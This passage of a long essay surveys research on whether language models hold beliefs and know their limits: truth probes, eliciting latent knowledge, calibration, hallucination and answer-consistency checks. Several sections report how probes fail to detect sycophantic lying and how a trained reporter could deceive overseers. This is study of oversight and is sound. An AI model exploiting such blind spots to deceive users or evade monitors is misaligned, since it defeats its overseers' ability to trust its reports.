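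They also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns France a higher probability than any other country, but France makes the sentence false. True statements containing "not" therefore tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the truth probes must have been using something else as well.

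Finally, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used the truth direction. They added it to the model's internal activity while the model read a false translation, then checked whether the model labelled the statement "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, their best direction scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for making true statements seem false. The direction that the standard algorithm found from the same training statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52, even though it classified translations about as well. A probe can therefore classify statements accurately without identifying what the model relies on.

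Conversely, a direction that classifies truth poorly may still change a model's verdict. One such direction, which separated likely from unlikely text, scored 0.70 and 0.54. This may be partly because true translations are usually also probable, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among those they could not explain. So changing a model's verdict by pushing along a direction does not prove that the direction represents truth.

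### Negations, bananas and Alice

Levinstein and Herrmann tested how well their probes handled the word "not". On statements of scientific fact, probes trained on other subjects were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

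Marks and Tegmark suggest as an explanation that a probe might detect whether the words in a statement are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. This would work for "Beijing is in China", but "Beijing is not in China" contains the same associated words and is false. They found that training probes on statements together with their opposites usually made them transfer better to new subjects, presumably because association then no longer helps distinguish true statements from false ones.

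The method without labels did worse. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to simple statements and their negations, it achieved a very low loss, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible. In the last layer, its average score was 0.97 for statements without a "not" and 0.04 for statements with one. It had learned to detect negation, which is enough to achieve a low loss. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but did not.

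Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the difficulty is general. A probe could track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of letters. It would give the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and do the opposite when it doesn't. The two scores would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero. The loss therefore cannot distinguish this probe from one that tracks truth. Whether training would produce such a probe depends on what stands out in the network's activity, which the proof does not address, so the researchers also ran experiments.

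In the first, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes sorted the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. Many probes sorted the texts by the added word instead, some perfectly.

Real questions don't have "Banana" added to them, so the next experiment used a more natural prompt. It described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost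 half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search reproduced her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random numbers they started from.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether the opinion in the prompt matched the answer that followed it, without representing Alice's view at all. In either case, the probes did not detect whether the answer was true. A probe trained with labels worked well in every experiment, so the network did contain that information. Without labels, the method had no way to determine which of several prominent features was the right one.

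They expect better consistency tests to have the same problem, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs may also be consistent.

### Where truth directions transfer

Labelled probes have since improved, and researchers have studied more closely where they work. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used five kinds of statement:

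| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information (an example of behaviour that people generally accept as right) |

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds also worked well on the other four. This is striking because the truth of a statement about Frodo, unlike one about water, depends on a novel.

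The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model gives an answer because the user favours it. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context. They then asked again, adding a biography in which the user gave a preferred answer and claimed, for instance, to have a doctorate in mathematics. If the model switched to the preferred answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

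Some of these switches may not be lies. A student who gives up an answer when a mathematician disagrees may really have changed their mind, and the model's internal state might likewise have changed with its answer. If so, a probe that read beliefs would correctly classify the new answer as honest. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on the sycophantic cases could identify them almost perfectly, so these cases do differ internally from those in which the model kept its answer. But that alone does not show that the difference is whether the model believes what it asserts.

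Probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies in this test, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations should have scored close to 1. The result suggests the probes tracked neither consistently.

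A probe trained on all these kinds of data together did about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. A general direction therefore exists, but training on one kind of statement does not find it. Many directions can separate true statements about triangles from false ones, and nothing in the training favors the one that also works for flattery. Ying and colleagues conclude that networks contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work everywhere to those that work for a single subject.

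Part of the failure on sycophancy seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter model without that training, and 0.62 in the chatbot version.

The general direction does not seem to control what the model answers. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap between the log probabilities that a smaller Llama model assigned to the right answer and to a wrong one of the same type. They then steered the model by adding a direction to its activity, as Marks and Tegmark had done. Directions specific to one subject widened the gap by an average of 0.05, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07, making the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction mixes factual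 truth with sycophancy, since a direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They suggest using general directions to monitor models but not to correct them. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, though, a signal that the model doesn't use is a weak candidate for a belief.

### Truths that the model has to work out

Results also depend on which layer researchers probe. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer onwards, the probes classified other statements of the same form almost perfectly. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they consistently scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers didn't make this error. Vicidomini found a similar reversal in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the AUROC fell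 from 0.981 on ordinary statements to 0.079 on negated ones. A direction based on both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) explained the failures on negation by proposing two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found both. The reversing direction dominated in early layers, the two were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers and still found failures, so the choice of layer cannot explain all of them.

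The signal was also weaker when the model had to do more than recall a fact. For example, checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires knowing where the cities are and counting. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes worked well for sums like 37 + 15 = 52, but those trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13.

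Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. The model might be unable to work out the longer expressions without writing out the steps, in which case it would have no belief about them for the probes to detect. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may have a clear signal for these sums.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city, the truth direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements might therefore fail on the same statements in a conversation, where users usually ask questions.

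### True, false and neither

Most probes are built on the assumption that a statement is either true or false, and that true and false statements lie at opposite ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) reject both assumptions in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. A model's training may support neither a statement nor its negation, but a probe with only two categories will still put the statement in one of them, possibly with high confidence.

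Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers adapted the probes to give no answer when confidence was low. They therefore trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", which could use the activity at every word rather than just the last. Combined, these probes were more accurate than the standard ones and transferred better to new subjects.

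The directions for "true" and "false" did not point in exactly opposite directions, as they would if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also calculated how many independent directions the two represented and got 1.93, on a scale where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two fully separate directions. So a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false", much as a lack of evidence that a garden is in Okayama is not evidence that it is somewhere else.

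The "neither" signal is harder to interpret. The model was never trained on the word "Staakess", so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names rather than a lack of support for the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that they need to check whether invented names are a good substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge. A claim that puts a well-known person in the wrong town could be just as unsupported, even though every word in it is familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is truthful.

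### How a truth direction could arise

Language models are trained to predict text, so it is not obvious why a network should separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that describes the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most to describe the Earth as flat too. Detecting the first falsehood can help a model predict the second.

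They built a very small network to test the idea. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Usually both attributes were correct, but in the remaining examples random ones replaced both. If a share ρ of the examples is true, a model that has worked out from the first half whether an example is true can reduce its average error on the final attribute by up to

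H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true. It falls to about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, but even that was enough for a truth direction to appear in the experiments.

Within about 1,000 steps of training, the network had memorised the correct attribute for each subject, and it predicted that attribute whether the first half of the example was true or false. After about 7,500 steps, a direction that separated true examples from false ones suddenly appeared. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct attribute in false examples.

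Ravfogel and colleagues could also see how the simplest version of the network did this. It combines a signal for the expected attribute with an opposing signal for the attribute that appeared in the text. If the two attributes match, the signals mostly cancel, leaving a small total. A later step rescales every total to the same size, which enlarges the other signals in the true examples, including the prediction of the next attribute. The network therefore predicts the next attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one, even though it has no rule about truth.

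Real text is far messier, and there is little direct evidence that falsehoods cluster in it. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as definitely not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article can correctly report that something did not happen, so this does not show that false statements cluster. The behaviour of a real model is better evidence. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after false sentences than after true ones, and steering the model along its truth direction partly corrected this.

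In the small network, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in training. If most of the examples had put Kōrakuen in Osaka, the network would have memorised Osaka, and its truth direction would have marked Okayama as false. This explanation of how truth directions arise gives no reason to expect them to be right where the training text is mostly wrong.

### What the model knows and what a person would think

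At best, then, a probe detects what a model represents as true, whether or not it is true. Even a perfect probe of the Nvidia model's beliefs would presumably have given "Jensen Huang runs Nvidia" a high score while Colette Kress was in charge.

It is also hard to be sure that a probe detects even the model's beliefs, because probes learn from human-written labels. A label records what a person believes, and the model may have a different belief or none. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." The statement is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no belief for the label to match. Labels can also be wrong or debatable. One of Azaria and Mitchell's statements was that humans have five senses, which leaves out balance. If the labels include common mistakes, a probe that detects what people commonly believe will match them better than one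 that detects the truth.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts events there so well that it must in some sense know whether the diamond is still in place. Its owners see only what a camera shows. They want to train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers their questions, and reward it whenever its answer matches what they believe happened.

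Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One translates what the system knows into plain language, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match as long as the owners can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the second answers that it is safe. The owners cannot rule out the second reporter by adding more training examples of the same kind, because they would label any theft that fooled them as "safe".

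A probe trained on human labels could go wrong in the same way. On simple facts about cities, what the model knows and what a person would think nearly always agree, so a probe for either would pass the test. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements were too uncontroversial to separate truth from what people commonly believe. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would need cases where the model knows better than the people writing the labels, but nobody can label those cases reliably. This is a practical form of the problem of the criterion, since researchers need known truths to choose a good probe but want to use the probe to find truths they don't know.

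Burns and colleagues hoped to avoid the difficulty with labels by training without them, but a method without labels may detect the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompt, or the presence of a random word, rather than truth. Farquhar and colleagues think it is unclear which of the two difficulties is worse.

### Why a belief detector would still be useful

Defenders of probes can accept all this and reply that they don't need a truth detector. Ying and colleagues concede that people cannot always check whether a model's statement is true, but argue that probes can show when the model represents the statement as false. A doctor who lies about a test result and one who misreads it may give a patient the same wrong information, but a hospital would deal with them differently. Similarly, engineers who know that a model is asserting what it represents as false can look for whatever in its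 training rewards that. If the model is mistaken, they need to give it better information.

The reply is sound, though limited. It requires only that the model have fairly stable beliefs that a probe can find, not that it be right about everything. *The MASK Benchmark* offers some support for this, as it found that larger models more often gave consistent answers when asked about the same belief in different ways.

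It is less certain how often a probe would catch a model saying what it doesn't believe. Liu and colleagues compared probes with direct answers from two older models on three sets of questions. Only one set had a significant number of cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. On the other two, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. After they trained one of the models further on correct answers, asking it directly worked better than the probe on two of the three sets.

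Those models were not trained to please users or pursue goals, so their training did little to encourage deception. Later chatbots do give sycophantic answers, and probes trained on ordinary facts did little better than chance at detecting them. Probes trained on examples of sycophancy do detect it, but researchers can only collect examples of kinds of dishonesty they have already thought of. Ying and colleagues recommend training probes on data that is as varied as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

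## Whether a system can tell when it knows

Someone who has only a chat window cannot use probes, and would like the chatbot itself to indicate when it knows an answer and when it is guessing. To do so reliably, the chatbot would need knowledge about its own knowledge, and philosophers disagree about how much of that even people have.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something can also know that they know it. Jaakko Hintikka defended it in 1962 for a demanding kind of knowledge, which requires evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give a reason to drop the belief. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument, evidence that strong must rule out the possibility that one doesn't know, because discovering that one doesn't know would be a reason to drop the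 belief. Ordinary knowledge seems less demanding. For example, a toddler can know that the bath is hot without having the concept of knowledge.

Williamson's argument against the principle starts with something people seem unable to miss, which is whether they feel cold. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She concentrates on the question all morning, so if she is able to know that she feels cold, she does know it. But she cannot detect any change over a single millisecond. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out four claims about her that cannot all be true:

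1. She feels cold at dawn.
2. She does not feel cold at noon.
3. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
4. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn, so by claim 3 she knows it, and by claim 4 she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these steps through the morning implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 2. Claims 1 and 2 are part of the story, so either claim 3 or claim 4 is false.

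Williamson rejects claim 3. He defends claim 4 with an argument from safety. If her feeling of cold were to end within a millisecond, she could easily have had the same belief when it was false, so the belief would not be knowledge.

The argument extends to knowledge because people can gain knowledge gradually. Suppose a visitor walks through mist towards a sign that reads "Kōrakuen". At some point she can see it just well enough to know what it says. Her belief about the sign is now safe, but her belief that she *knows* what it says is not, because she could easily have held it one step earlier, when she was almost as confident but did not yet know. In principle, the same could happen to a language model, if models can know things at all. If engineers saved a copy after every small step of training, some copy would barely know where the Kōrakuen garden is, and could not safely judge that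 it knew.

Selim Berker asks why the woman could not stop believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling it. Her belief would then never be false, and claim 4 would fail. Srinivasan answers that safety also depends on what could have happened. Human beliefs do not track feelings to the millisecond, so even if this one happened to stop on time, it would have lasted slightly too long on a very similar morning. This is a good answer, but it depends on an empirical assumption about people. A program that compared a number in its memory with a fixed threshold might report the result with no lag, though that would not show whether the number matched the room's temperature.

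Several critics defend knowledge of one's own feelings but still give up the KK principle. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, objects that Williamson uses the wrong form of the safety rule, and suggests that feeling cold may be the same state as believing that one feels cold. But knowing something cannot be the same state as believing that one knows it, since people often wrongly think they know. *Anti-luminosity* also rejects the argument about feeling cold but offers its own counterexample to the KK principle.

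A defender of the principle might do better to deny that knowledge requires safety. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery and would have poisoned the water if she had lost. The drinker's belief that the water is pure could easily have been false, but many people would say the drinker knows it is pure.

### Testing a gauge by its own readings

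A reasoner who cannot tell by reflection whether it knows might examine its track record instead. In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described how this can go wrong. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, though she has never checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. She does this every day for weeks without looking into the tank, finds that the gauge has been right every time, and infers that it is reliable.

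Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Each step seems acceptable to a reliabilist, because Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her reasoning are all reliable. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge's reliability, since a gauge stuck at "full" would have produced the same perfect record. Vogel concluded that reliabilism makes it too easy to know that one's sources are reliable.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same trouble arises for every theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable. Requiring them to know that first leads to the problem of the criterion. A plausible diagnosis is that a test supports a conclusion only if it could have counted against that conclusion, and Roxanne's test could not have.

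Suppose a chatbot says that Kōrakuen is in Osaka, and a user asks it in a new conversation whether that is correct. If the same faulty association produces both replies, the second adds no evidence, like Roxanne's second look at the gauge. But this check can come out negative. The chatbot may reject its earlier answer, perhaps because random sampling happened to produce a wrong one, or because some mistakes are easier to recognise than to avoid. Asking again can therefore be useful, but measuring how useful requires comparing the results with answers established in some other way, since even a long run of "yes" replies could be wrong.

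### Calibration and what it leaves unsettled

Suppose someone makes that comparison and finds that the chatbot's confidence matches its success rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain calibration with a standard that the statistician A.P. Dawid set for weather forecasters in 1982. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, on about 80% of the days when it is 80%, and so on. Here are invented results for a perfectly calibrated chatbot that answers 1,000 questions:

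| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |

These figures help people decide which answers to check. But the 50 wrong answers in the 90% row have the same stated confidence as the 450 right ones. The chatbot can correctly estimate that about 50 of those answers are wrong without being able to identify which ones.

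Calibration also does not guarantee that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. If the chatbot stated 76% confidence in every answer, it would still be perfectly calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that always gave wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would also be perfectly calibrated.

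Language models are often well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training. OpenAI's GPT-4 followed this pattern on multiple-choice questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the preferred of two replies, raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points but hardly changed their accuracy.

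Calibration on one set of questions may also fail to carry over to another. Moon adjusted models' confidence to fit their results on the trivia set TriviaQA, then used the adjusted confidence to decide which questions they should answer in PopQA, another trivia set. With a cut-off of 75%, the models did worse than if they had answered nothing, because they were right less often than their adjusted confidence predicted. Choosing which set of questions to use when judging calibration is another case of the generality problem.

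### Whether the confidence belongs to the model

Calibration requires only that probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A thermometer could support well-calibrated forecasts of frost without having any confidence in them. Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods measure a model's credences, but they accept that a model may plausibly have some. They also think that researchers mean their claims about credences literally, so those claims could be mostly false.

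A numerical example illustrates their concern about the user's settings. Suppose a model gives "Okayama" a probability of 0.8 and "Osaka" 0.2. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely word. At the standard temperature of 1, about 80% of the replies will be "Okayama". At 0.5 the share rises to 94%, and at 2 it falls to 67%. The network is the same at each setting, so it would be odd if its credence changed with the temperature.

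Researchers could settle on one temperature, but they would need a reason to think it reveals the model's credence. Other methods give different numbers. In Moon's tests, models almost always stated confidence close to the maximum, and their stated confidence often did not match their decisions about whether to answer. Models may still have credences, since people's stated confidence can also differ from their behaviour. But these discrepancies make a well-calibrated number weak evidence that a model knows how much it knows.

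### Why predicting text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked why models make confident false statements in the first place. They compared generating an answer with judging one. Suppose half the items on a test are valid replies and half are plausible errors chosen at random, and the task is to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as a judge: it passes a reply as valid if it gives the reply more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

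generating error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous replies to a question, and δ is the gap between how often the model's output passes as valid and how often the training text does. Suppose the questions ask for birthdays, so each has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. If the model misjudges 20% of the test items and δ is 0.01, at least 0.40 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 38%, of the replies it generates will be errors.

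For example, a model that predicts text well will produce a date for a birthday that never appeared in its training text, because a date usually follows a person's name and the words "was born on". The model has no reason to prefer one date to another, so it will almost certainly be wrong. For the same reason, it would fail to judge whether a given date is correct. Both failures happen even if every sentence in the training text is true.

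The share of facts that appear only once in a text indicates how many are missing from it, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, their theorem gives a minimum of about 18%, minus δ. They expect most of these errors to be on birthdays missing from the text, since a large model may well memorise a birthday it has seen once.

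The account fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but it fits invented book and article references less well, because most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less well than a database does. Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted one.

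The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make things up, but it would be a poor predictor of text, so δ would be large. The second stage of training can make a model behave more like this program.

The mathematics also does not explain what makes a statement false. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, from 2024, defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth missing from Wikipedia. The newer proof allows any set of replies to count as errors, so someone still has to decide which ones do.

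### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive later training to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published with the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better.

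They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). The expected score is then p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. Answering at 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, answering at 75% breaks even, and answering at 90% gains 0.6.

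Under ordinary grading, the calibrated chatbot scores 760 points if it answers all 1,000 questions and 450 if it gives only the answers in which it has 90% confidence. With t = 0.75, answering everything scores 760 − 3 × 240 = 40 points, and giving only the 90% answers scores 450 − 3 × 50 = 300. The cautious strategy now scores higher, though it still produces 50 wrong answers.

The grading argument clearly shows an incentive to guess, but not how much of the hallucination problem that incentive causes. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and it released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite the model's lower accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no room for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

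Moon raises a more serious objection: a model may decline more questions without following the threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that told a model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether the models gave it.

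Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A lower threshold should lead to more answers, but the model answered 17% of questions at the untrained threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. With training on four thresholds, the answer rate rose as the threshold fell. But after either kind of training, asking for a reply of a few words made the model answer over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

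These results do not refute the proposal, since developers of larger models could train for it much more thoroughly. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models did decline more questions as the stated penalty rose. They were still overconfident, because all four would have scored higher by never answering when the penalty was 3 or 9 points.

Another solution is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had a model judge its own answers and kept only those it gave more than a 75% chance of being correct. With a penalty of 3 points, this scored −0.89 per question, far worse than the 0 for never answering. Moon then adjusted the model's judgements using questions with known answers, which provided an independent check, as looking into the tank would have for Roxanne. The score rose to +0.02 with 200 of these questions and +0.04 with 2,540, only slightly better than never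 answering.

### Comparing repeated answers

Another method, which needs no answer key, is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who led the work on hallucination. The disagreement alone showed that at least two of the dates were wrong.

Simple comparison would treat "Okayama" and "It's in Okayama" as different answers. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar therefore proposed semantic entropy in 2023, which groups replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups:

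semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of replies in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a user asks ten times where Kōrakuen is. If eight replies mean Okayama and two mean Osaka, the semantic entropy is about 0.72 bits. Ten replies naming ten different cities would give about 3.3 bits, and ten replies that all mean the same thing would give 0.

Repeated sampling can reveal errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors built into the weights. Ten replies of "Osaka" also score 0. If a model has learned a common mistake, it will repeat it, and the agreement among its replies will make the mistake look well supported. The Nvidia model would likewise have named Jensen Huang every time during the eleven days when that answer was wrong.

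Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first, and if not, it declined to answer. Their published scores imply these results, to within about a percentage point:

| Model | Asked once: right / wrong / declined | With the check: right / wrong / declined |
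|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Claude's, but it also removed some right answers. One in four of the answers that GPT-5 still gave was wrong.

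The table also shows that a model can know more without being better at recognising what it doesn't know. Gemini got the most questions right, but when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 97% of the time. Claude got the fewest right, but gave a wrong answer in about 48% of such cases.

Newer models have since replaced all four, but figures for the newer ones are harder to find. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. On nearly nine in ten of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination has fallen substantially since the early models. Some models now know more, and some decline more often, but the two improvements do not always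 occur together.

### What text alone can reveal

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that there is no fully reliable way to tell from an answer's wording if it has support, even for a careful reader or a second model acting as judge. They imagine asking a model what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't.

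Their first proof assumes that the model's reply depends only on the question. With a probability of at least 1 − ε in each case, an honest model would have to give the right answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. If ε is below 0.5, these two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The proof is correct but limited, because it treats the model as the same in both cases. If the study exists, the training text may include it, and the model's weights would then differ. The proof applies only where the facts have had no effect on the model, and a person in that position would be equally unable to tell.

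Their second proof concerns training. Suppose a supervisor rewards good answers but has no practical way to check an obscure one. A true report of the study and a plausible invention then get the same reward, so the model cannot learn from the rewards when to give that answer and when to decline. Adding judges does not help if each sees only what the last one passed on. It can help if a judge consults an outside source, a case Mason and Anand exclude from the proof. A model might also learn honesty from questions the supervisor can check and apply it to the others, but this is not guaranteed.

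The text of an answer still gives some evidence of whether it was invented. Mason and Anand tested four small models on 100 questions with known answers and 100 designed to provoke inventions, such as questions about people who do not exist. Invented answers tended to be longer. The models also stated higher confidence when inventing, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is guessing. A reader who knew this could judge answers better by trusting the confident ones less, at least until developers trained the pattern away.

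Mason and Anand prefer a signal that isn't in the text itself, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens as it writes. This signal had an AUROC of 0.76. Without any checks, 75.8% of the models' responses were acceptable. Checking the most suspicious 30% of responses raised this to 87.6% when ranking them by length, and to 90.2% when ranking them by token probabilities.

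They argue that ordinary training cannot alter this signal without also affecting whether answers are correct. Moon's results count partly against that, since preference training made models more confident but no more accurate. However, it barely changed how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, and people need that ranking to choose which answers to check.

The signal failed on references to published work, where the models wrote invented ones more confidently than real ones, perhaps because a plausible author and year are easier to produce than the actual details. A user checking whether Dr Yamamoto's study exists would do better to look it up in a catalogue.

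## Fluent text, grounding and the reader's trust

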